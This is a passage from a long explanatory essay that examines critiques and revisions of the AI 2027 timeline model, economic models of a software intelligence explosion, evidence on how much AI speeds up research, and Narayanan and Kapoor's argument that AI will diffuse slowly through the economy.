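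The other fixed number, the 15-minute starting horizon, is less of a problem. If the true horizon were half that, the steady curve would reach every milestone 4.5 months later.

### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A much larger change to the starting horizon makes the model behave very strangely, because the time to infinity, T / (1 − r), doesn't depend on the starting horizon. A reader tested this by replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter, and the model still gave about a 6% chance of a superhuman coder in 2025.

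Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years on the steady curve. On the superexponential curve, reaching Jurkovic's month and a half would take about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds and 29 months from 15 minutes, so a vastly worse AI would be only about 15 months behind.

Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that titotal lowered the AI's starting time horizon but should also have lengthened its initial doubling time. They think doublings get easier because the AI is more capable, not because time has passed. The doubling time of an AI that starts at 15 nanoseconds should therefore begin much longer and fall to 4.5 months by the time the AI reaches 15 minutes. The first doubling would then take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years.

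This makes the idea behind the curve defensible, but the code is still flawed because it let people change the starting horizon without changing the doubling time. Zvi agrees that this breaks the model, but he thinks it matters little for a forecast that always starts at 15 minutes.

### The backwards test and a nine-month bug

titotal's most productive test was to run the model backwards and compare it with what had already happened. The results were poor, and a bug in the fifth step turned out to be largely responsible.

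Lifland had estimated that AI was making algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The code had to fill in the values between. It used the geometric mean for the halfway point:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1

Lifland had meant to do this with the *extra* speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the 1 back:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9

AI 2027 assumed that half of AI progress came from algorithms and half from computing power, which AI research wouldn't speed up. So halfway to a superhuman coder, the published model had AI progressing about twice as fast overall, instead of the roughly 1.4 times Lifland had intended.

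The error is more obvious when the model is run backward in time, because the faulty multiplier falls below 1 before 2025, as if AI tools had made researchers slower than they would have been without AI. By titotal's calculation, the model implied that algorithms were improving 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup from AI was between 3% and 30%.

Correcting the bug delayed the simpler model's median by nine months. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential curve fit it worse. A rough version of the test, which ignores the multiplier, shows why. METR's figure for the horizon of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, is about two seconds. Running the superexponential curve back from 15 minutes to that date gives about four seconds, while the exponential curve, which doubles every 4.5 months, gives about a seventh of a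 second.

Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that the good fit is partly luck, since they hadn't tried the test before publishing. They also distrust METR's oldest figures, which come from a different kind of task. Zvi thinks titotal asked too much here, because the curves describe effects that should mostly appear in the future. But a model based on that view should have the effects start later. The test was still worth running, because it revealed a bug that had moved the forecast by nine months.

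### The published graph, and the curves nobody published

The *AI 2027* website illustrated its forecast with a graph of METR's data and a line rising through it. titotal discovered that the line didn't come from the model. The graph's caption described doublings that got 15% easier each time, while the model used 10%. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

Kokotajlo and Alexander had pointed to new AI models landing near this line as evidence for their prediction, though Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to be sure. The authors apologised. They later found that the line didn't even show 15%, because of another bug.

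In AI 2027's defence, the line was higher in 2025 than the typical path in its real model. Results that landed on the line were therefore ahead of the real forecast, and the correct graph would have made AI 2027's case look stronger. Still, the line was a sketch, so readers who compared new data with it were mistaken in thinking they were testing the model's predictions.

titotal then drew some more lines. METR had only 11 data points at the time, and a flexible enough formula can pass close to all of them and go almost anywhere afterwards. One of titotal's curves reached an infinite horizon by 2030. Another fitted the past about equally well and reached a few months. In a set of six, the most aggressive met both Lifland's and Jurkovic's requirements in mid-2026, METR's seven-month trend met them in 2035 and 2031, and a curve that levelled off never met either. titotal didn't endorse any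 of the six.

Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this passage and wrote that it would have fit on their own blog. They are right that it doesn't refute them, since their simulations already included several kinds of curve. But it means that only the arguments about long tasks and infinite horizons, not the data, can justify the 45% they put on the superexponential curve.

The second model also relied on judgement. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which suggested that AI would match the best humans in 2026. titotal found that the code never used this result. It used date ranges that the forecasters had typed in, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The forecasters say the fitted curve informed these ranges, and they have since made this clearer. They also agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point,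 and dropped it from later models.

### Whether a flawed model beats none

The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and the same to another critic, Peter Johnson, who had suggested or inspired the May changes. The largest of these was a better way of modeling how research gets harder as people make progress. With Lifland's settings, all the corrections together moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

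In their first response, a June comment, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the critique to make no significant difference to their median. Lifland later edited the comment to say that it plausibly would. They still defend their main conclusion that a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility, and a 30% chance is enough for that. Lifland said that even someone who rejected the superexponential curve entirely should get a little over 10% if they accepted the rest of the model.

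titotal's deeper objection was to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models". A physicist expects a model to have a strong theory behind it or a good record of matching data, and this one had neither. titotal's advice was to make plans that work whatever AI does, and not to trust anyone's date.

Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that nobody can avoid guessing. Someone deciding whether to spend several years and a lot of money on law school has to guess what lawyers will be doing in the 2030s. If they ignore AI because forecasts are unreliable, they act as though it will arrive late. Lifland and Kokotajlo compare their work to the war games armies use to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan, and argue that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone."

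Zvi largely agrees with them. He thinks hardly anything else people say about the future of AI would survive an inspection as thorough as titotal's. He also thinks the criticisms change the dates but not the basic story, in which AI starts doing AI research and progress speeds up. He concedes that being the least bad model isn't enough and that a model must reach some minimum quality to be useful, but he thinks this one did. *The practical value of flawed models* is harsher about the mathematics. Its author had tried the code and set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero because it looked suspicious, but also thinks titotal is much too confident about the philosophical conclusion.

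The law-school example also counts against AI 2027. A student might have decided to enrol only if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was below 40%. She would have stayed away if she had relied on the original model, but enrolled if she had relied on the corrected one. Using a model with an undiscovered bug, and no range on how much faster each doubling gets, could easily have been worse for her than asking a few sensible people. The published table would have helped, though, because the FutureSearch forecasters were looking at the same evidence and gave a median of 2033.

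A reader commenting on Zvi's post also pointed out that when the central guess is two years away, AI can arrive at most two years early, but it can arrive decades late. Forecasters who admit that their model may be badly wrong should therefore usually expect a later date than the model gives. Lifland had done this when he chose 2030 as his overall forecast, although his two models gave 2027 and 2028. By December 2025 he thought the adjustment had been right so far.

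The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that people who predict AI doom should submit their work to journals. Zvi answered that titotal's public critique was the peer review, and that traditional peer review is broken. But another commenter noted that most of the people who will ever read *AI 2027* had read it before titotal's critique came out.

### Medians that moved later, then earlier

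In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a single new one. The new model keeps the superexponential curve, but in the central case each doubling takes 8% less time than the last. It changes the milestone from a superhuman coder to an "automated coder". An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. An automated coder doesn't have to be 30 times faster than anyone, so dates for the two milestones aren't quite comparable.

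Journalists reported that the *AI 2027* team had pushed back its forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, answered that their views had shifted gradually. Lifland's median for AGI, for instance, was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 when the scenario came out and 2033 in July 2025. The team had caused some of the confusion itself, because the website for its new model opened with Lifland's settings, which gave later dates than Kokotajlo's. The team then made Kokotajlo's settings the default.

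The forecast dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the team's timelines slightly more. The team also added evidence about company revenue and how much AI speeds up its users' work, so the forecast now depends less on METR's horizons.

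The forecasters moved their median date back and then forward, but these changes were small compared with the original ranges, some of which ran past 2050. A median ought to move when the evidence does, so the changes don't show that the forecasters know nothing.

### What a correct date would prove

In an early check on their predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo looked at GPT-5, which had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025. They calculate that this meant a doubling time of about seven months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about four months counting from the publication of their model. The first figure would put AI back on METR's slow trend and the second would keep it on the fast one, so a single data point does little to settle which trend is right. They also seem to have miscounted the time between 1 April and 7 August as 3.2 months. It is a little over four,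 which makes the second doubling time more than five months.

The next results were much better for them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Lifland and Jurkovic had used METR's original finding that 80% horizons are about a fifth as long, which would give Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of roughly 2.4 hours, or 144 minutes. The three curves in the table above reach 49, 95 and 115 minutes a year after the 15-minute start. The comparison is rough, partly because METR had since changed its tasks, but AI was clearly well ahead of the seven-month trend.

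This supports the forecast's initial doubling time of 4.5 months, which titotal thought gave too much weight to a recent burst of progress. It doesn't support the superexponential, because a steady doubling every three or four months would explain the result just as well. One of titotal's six curves was like that, and it reached Jurkovic's requirement in mid-2027 and Lifland's in mid-2029.

One version of the model has already failed. titotal calculated that the superexponential curve with Jurkovic's median settings would reach his month-and-a-half horizon in mid-2026. That summer, the AI Futures Project was still forecasting an automated coder for a later date. The multiplier bug explains some of the error, but the published model included that bug.

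If a superhuman coder does arrive in 2027 or 2028, many people will say that *AI 2027* was right. Its authors would deserve credit for taking an early date seriously when most people didn't, but the coder's arrival would be much weaker evidence for their model, since any year from 2027 to 2033 falls inside every range in their original table. A better test would be whether doublings get faster as tasks get longer. By early 2027, two years after the start, the steady 4.5-month curve gives an 80% horizon of 10 hours and the superexponential one gives 38, but METR's measurements become unreliable at about the point where the two curves separate.

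## Whether AI research by AI would feed on itself

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives within a year of the AI programmer because AI speeds up AI research. Chip factories take years to build, so progress that fast would have to come mostly from better software on chips the company already has. Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's forecast, now works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. In March 2025 he and Daniel Eth argued that such a "software intelligence explosion" is plausible. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, were among those who doubted that it would progress far.

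Much of the dispute concerns the size of two numbers in an equation that economists first wrote to describe human inventors.

### The growth model

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by its efficiency, so that if A doubles, a company gets the same result from half as much computation. Let R be research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their skill and speed. Then

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

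The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. Researchers duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, so λ is usually below 1. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52%. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same team's rate of progress falls by about 29% each time the software doubles in quality.

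While people do the research, R grows only when companies hire more of them. Now suppose AI does all of it. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, progress speeds up as the software improves. Economists usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The three cases below assume that λ = 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months.

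| β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3.7 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 15% longer | 10 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. In the top row, the curve reaches infinity after seven and a half years, for the same reason as the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

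The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The bottom row shows why that doesn't follow, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### Measuring r

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If software improves at a steady rate for years, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset new ideas getting harder to find. Then r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software quality and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes r equal to 1.

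Both inputs to r are very uncertain. Researchers have estimated that algorithms become more efficient each year by a factor of 1.5 for small models, 2.5 for the largest ones, 3, 3.5, or 10 if one counts every stage of training. If research effort triples each year, those estimates give an r of 0.4, 0.8, 1, 1.1 and 2.1 respectively. The growth rate of research effort is also partly a guess, because the companies don't publish how they divide their research spending between people and chips.

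Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI research fall between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimates appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. They call the uncertainty substantial. Davidson and Eth are also among the authors, so the paper isn't an independent check on Forethought.

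Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for shortages of computing power and for AI getting cleverer as well as more numerous. They put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

That 60% depends almost entirely on where they put the ends of the range. They spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, which leaves 58% of it above 1. If they had chosen 0.3 to 2.7, only 45% would be above 1, and an explosion would look slightly unlikely. The data aren't precise enough to rule out a change of that size.

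### Forethought's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold the company's computing power fixed from then on. Besides r, they need to estimate how much faster software progress becomes on the first day and how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. Their median estimate for the immediate speed-up is a factor of 8, with a range from 2 to 32. They put the limit at between a million and ten thousand trillion times the software's efficiency on that first day.

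They then draw values from these ranges many times. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of ordinary AI progress happen within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years do. They think thirty years of progress in one year would need a major paradigm shift.

Most of the three-year result comes from the immediate speed-up, and the feedback loop adds rather little. Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. Software progress at eight times the usual rate, with no new chips, would therefore produce four years of ordinary AI progress in one year, even if the rate never rose further.

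In a typical run, progress doesn't accelerate for long. The model lowers r a little with each doubling, so that r reaches zero at the limit. Suppose r starts at 1.2 and software at the limit is ten billion times better than at the start, or about 33 doublings away. Then r falls below 1 after five or six doublings, when the software is around 45 times better. Progress then slows, though from a very high speed. A large r matters much more for the ten-year outcome.

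So a sceptic has at least as much reason to examine the eightfold figure as r. Davidson and Houlden based it on surveys of AI researchers, a list of things that AI systems doing research could do, and a simple growth formula. They admit to much guesswork and call the whole model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". They also assume that nobody pauses to check that the new systems are safe. Pausing would slow progress, and LessWrong writers want companies to do it but doubt that they would.

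### Whether the experiments would run out of chips

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing to train the final versions of its models, and most of the rest went to experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that the chips of one leading company, which now employs thousands of people, could run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers. But these AI researchers would have to share the chips with their own experiments.

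Davidson and Houlden allow for this by splitting research effort into thinking, L, and computing power for experiments, C:

R = L^α × C^(1 − α)

This formula leaves out some constants. With C fixed, better software raises only L, so the exponent λ shrinks to λα. In the top row of the table above, each doubling took 7% less time than the last. If α is 0.7, λα is 0.42, and each doubling takes about 6% more time than the last. The explosion disappears whenever α is below 0.83.

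This formula is also fairly favorable to Forethought's case, because it implies that a company could make up for any shortage of chips by adding enough thinkers. But AI research may be more like a restaurant with one oven, which can't cook ten times as many dinners by hiring ten times as many cooks. In that case, economists would call chips and thinkers complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other.

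Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for chips, using the records of leading companies. When they ignore the size of experiments, companies seem able to do so quite easily. When they assume that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, researchers and chips look like complements, and Chan and colleagues accept that on this assumption a software-only explosion would be impossible. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

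The usual reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computation that experiments need. If a company needs half as much computation to train a model of a given quality, it can train twice as many test models on the same chips. That works as long as small experiments reliably predict the results of large ones. Researchers already extrapolate from very small models, and AI might learn to do it better, but a technique that helps a small model may be useless in a large one.

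Hans Gundlach and colleagues found something that makes the problem harder. Algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones, which suggests that many improvements pay off only when a company also has more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. (C now stands for capability.) If A and T are both 10, C is 100. If AI researchers then make the algorithms a thousand times better without any new chips, C is still 100.

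They also offer an explanation more favourable to Forethought. People may have discovered algorithms suited to growing computing power because that is what they had. If the supply of chips had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of those chips.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that could settle much of this, in which a company gives some teams twice as many researchers and others twice as many chips. Because the experiment would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more they think they would achieve in each case.

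### Steps that stay slow

Some research takes time no matter how many clever workers a company has. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Suppose a new generation of models takes a year, including three months of training, and AI reduces the other nine months to nothing. Progress would then be four times as fast, but it would not speed up further unless training also got shorter.

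Luuk, who argues that intelligence can't make an experiment finish sooner, simulated researchers who choose which ideas to test. Even a researcher who always picked the best available idea needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test took one. Waiting for experiments slows AI research less than drug research, because AI experiments are mostly programs.

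A company can get around the training problem by continuing to improve a model it has already trained, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the next run. Davidson and Houlden ran a version of their simulation that used some of the software progress to make training faster, and their main conclusion still held.

AI may also be much better at one part of the research than at another. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI learns to improve only one. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%, and making it free cuts it by 50%. The cost then stops falling until AI gets better at the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", and expect AI to help most where it can check the answer quickly. For example, it might speed up the code that runs on a chip, but code that is already 50% efficient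 can become at most twice as fast.

A long enough series of spurts could still look like an explosion. Davidson and three co-authors showed in a 2026 paper that growth in a model can explode despite the bottlenecks if companies automate the remaining tasks quickly enough, in hardware as well as software. Chan and colleagues say nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

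Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Companies have got round this in mathematics and programming by letting a model attempt problems and learn from which attempts succeed. AI research suits that method well, and much better than biology does, because an AI can change a training program and see whether the result improves.

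### Thorstad's burden of proof

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad attacks the older, less mathematical argument made by Good and the philosopher David Chalmers. They reasoned that if people can build a machine slightly more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build a slightly more intelligent one, and so on until machines are far more intelligent than people. Thorstad thinks it is an extraordinary claim that intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a long time, and that its supporters have offered far too little evidence for it. He adds that good ideas get harder to find, that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential step, and that hardware improvements will eventually reach physical limits.

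Computer chips are a standard example of diminishing returns to research. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that by 2014 it took about 18 times as many researchers as in 1971 to keep the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years or so. Research effort had therefore doubled a little over four times, while the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about 21 times, so r was around 5. That is compatible with an intelligence explosion, because if chips had been able to do the research themselves, progress would have sped up enormously even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Diminishing returns don't refute the model, since it already includes them as β and only their size is in dispute.

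Thorstad also argues that enormous growth in computing power has produced only modest, steady growth in what computers can do. In chess, for example, Erdil estimates in a 2025 conversation recorded by Epoch AI that going from the level of an ordinary club player, rated 1200, to that of a world champion, rated 2800, took about 100,000 times more computation and software progress combined. That is roughly 100 rating points for each doubling.

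This is a fair warning against treating a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of intelligence, but progress can still accelerate. If the doublings come faster, so do the 100-point steps, and a machine that gains them steadily will still pass the world champion. The same pattern seems to hold for language models. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate equivalent to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each doubling, and that gain has stayed nearly constant as training computation has grown by many orders of magnitude.

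Thorstad's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Forethought has improved on a loose argument by replacing it with a precise one, but a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 wouldn't convince anyone who started out thinking an explosion very improbable. It should, however, stop them from calling an explosion impossible.

### Erdil and Barnett on ordinary work

Amodei has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Barnett finds this misleading. He expects most of the value of AI to come from enormous numbers of machines doing ordinary work, such as manufacturing, maintenance and organising other workers. Scientists' pay is only a tiny part of the economy. Erdil adds that automating mathematics, for example, wouldn't suddenly lead to many new inventions, because mathematics is one input to a process that probably has hundreds of bottlenecks.

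Erdil and Barnett agree about this but disagree about dates. Asked when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running, Erdil gave a median of about 35 years and Barnett 10 to 15. Barnett gave a 70–80% chance that cheap AI as good as people at everything would lead to an economic explosion, with growth of 30% a year.

Erdil expects a long wait because AI had improved much faster at mathematics than at carrying out simple plans. Claude had learned from every published guide to the video game *Pokémon Red* but still took about 72 hours to get out of a cave. He thinks this gap is to be expected. Nearly everyone can carry out a plan or pick up a fork, which suggests that evolution selected strongly for those abilities and that they will be hard for machines. Chess ability varies hugely between people because evolution did not select for it.

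He admitted that in 2023 he had thought an AI capable of gold at the Mathematical Olympiad might take twice as long as it did, and that a leading company would need about ten years to reach annual revenues of $30–100 billion. By 2025 he expected a company to reach that revenue by 2028 or 2029. The revenue changed his mind more than the mathematics, because customers pay for work they find useful. He cut his estimate of the time until an AI could do any remote job from 40 years to 30.

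His point about simple plans has held up less well. AI's scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026. Playing these games is far simpler than running a factory, but he had said he saw no clear trend in such abilities.

Erdil and Barnett's argument is mostly about the economy, and it could be right even if Forethought's feedback loop occurs. An AI doesn't have to be able to assemble furniture to find a better way of training AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which help with everything else. They think faster progress in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term. Mathematics and software might then advance dramatically while the economy grows slowly.

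The two sides disagree about how long the feedback loop would last. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms, which is about two years of progress at the recent pace. Davidson and Houlden expect an improvement of at least several factors of ten.

The ordinary workers Erdil and Barnett describe could also strengthen slower feedback loops, because their earnings would pay for more chips and data. These loops take longer than changing a program, so Cunningham and colleagues leave them out when they put numbers into their model.

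### Measuring how much AI helps

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for about five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards thought it had saved 20%, but they took 19% longer with it.

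The trial was small, the programmers knew their code unusually well, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, now very old models. It is therefore weak evidence of how much AI helps today. The finding that skilled people can misjudge even whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down has held up better.

METR reported on a larger follow-up in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to finish tasks about 18% sooner with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. METR didn't trust the result much, because many programmers liked the tools too much to submit tasks they might have to do without them. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most, so the true benefit was probably larger.

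Since then the evidence has come mainly from surveys and from the companies. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 thought AI made them between 1.4 and 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's researchers estimated that it made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But the usefulness of code doesn't rise in proportion to its length, and the survey respondents may have overestimated their gains, as the programmers in the trial did.

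Anthropic has tried to measure research more directly. Chan and colleagues cite its estimate that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the share of work automated isn't the same as the increase in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

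Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers on choosing the next step in a project. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. This matters because many people expected judgement about what to try next to be the last thing AI would learn. But GPT-6 Astra still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

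### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues use these figures to ask whether progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. In the simple model, AI does all the research, so doubling the quality of the software doubles research effort. Today, doubling software quality raises research effort by less than that. The answer therefore depends on how much research effort rises with each point on the Epoch index. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself when each point raises research effort by at least 15%.

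Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If AI made no difference to researchers' productivity then and makes them four times as productive now, each point has raised productivity by about 9%. That is below the threshold, and they think fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

The conclusion is uncertain. At 9% per point, doubling the quality of the software raises research effort by about 48%, so the loop sustains itself if r is above roughly 1.8, and Ho and Whitfill's range for r goes up to 1.9. The gain per point may also have risen recently. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, each of those added about 19%, enough for the loop to sustain itself even if r were 1.

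Other errors would push the answer the other way. If AI has only doubled productivity, each point was worth 4%, and r would have to be about 3.6. Research also depends on more than programmers' time, so making programmers four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, and software isn't improving any faster, r is lower than they think.

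Chan and colleagues also say that AI hasn't reached the threshold but is probably approaching it. They cite an earlier version of Cunningham's paper for this, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The Epoch index gives a rough independent check. Its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. An explosion would eventually make it rise faster, which hasn't happened yet. This seems at odds with METR's November report that AI was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. Both could be true if progress would otherwise have slowed, because ideas were getting harder to find or companies were running short of something else. AI's help would then, so far, only have kept progress at its old pace.

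When METR surveyed forecasters in 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because an AI could build its successor unaided and still take as long as people do now.

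Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues want the companies to reveal how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI workers. Chan and colleagues would consider requiring such reports. They also want governments to prepare limits on how quickly capabilities may increase, much like the speed limit Amodei later proposed. They concede that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite, which is close to what Verdon fears.

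## Narayanan and Kapoor on how fast AI spreads through the economy

Hospitals, factories and law firms would still have to adopt a self-improving AI before it changed ordinary life. E/acc and LessWrong writers mostly assume that adoption would follow soon after somebody built a capable enough model. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, expect it to take decades. They explain why in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*.

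Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to have effects on a similar scale. In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objects that anything as big as electricity still sounds pretty abnormal. Narayanan's claim is mainly about pace. He thinks so much has to go right before a better model changes the economy that the effects will take "decades, not months or years".

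If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI spreads slowly through the economy, both schools' arguments are weaker. Andreessen blames slow AI development for deaths that AI could have prevented. But if hospitals take 20 years to adopt a new tool, a laboratory that waits 90 days before building its next model delays very few cures. LessWrong writers would have much more time than they fear to notice problems and get laws passed.

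### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often treat as one. Narayanan gives an example of each in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides named after the essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Chips, costs, and researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Rare but serious errors; knowledge that nobody has written down |
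| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits, training and safety rules |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | The time it takes to reorganise firms, laws and customs |

Self-driving cars show why products lag behind methods. As a car drives better, engineers can test it on more realistic roads, where it collects better data that further improves its driving. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess through a similar feedback loop in a few hours, because its mistakes couldn't hurt anyone. Self-driving cars needed more than two decades, because each step had to be reasonably safe before engineers could take the next one.

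Buyers are cautious too. Epic, a medical-records company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having already started treating the sepsis it was meant to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor also examined about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behavior, such as whether someone will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

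Even where mistakes do little harm, people change their habits slowly. Researchers estimated that in August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it helped with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. They put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875%, equivalent to 25% more output in those hours. Even if AI had doubled output in those hours, total output would have risen by at most 3.5%.

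For the last stage, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity. Factory owners at first gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving everything else where it was. The large gains came when they redesigned factories around production lines, which required new buildings, new ways of managing, and workers with different training. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

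Benchmarks measure only the first stage. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. The ability to draft a court filing would matter far more, but it is much harder to grade because good lawyers disagree about strategy.

### Claims that a better model could refute

These claims are all about diffusion, or how AI spreads through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument that AI's effects will be slow holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, so no test score can refute it.

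Narayanan and Kapoor also make some claims about capability, which a new model could prove wrong. They doubt that progress in AI research will suddenly start to speed up further progress, and they suspect that researchers have become stuck on the transformer. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, or at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. Elections are partly random, and Narayanan and Kapoor think good human forecasters are already close to the limit of how accurately they can be predicted.

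The prediction about persuasion already looks less secure. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as good as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had said beforehand that donations are a poor test, because people often give to charity willingly. So the prediction survives, but a tool that good at getting money from strangers would be useful for fraud.

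Like Pinker, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that intelligence is a single scale. They also think that worries about superintelligence should focus on power, the ability to change the world, rather than on intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare an AI with a person who uses AI, rather than a person working without it, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent.

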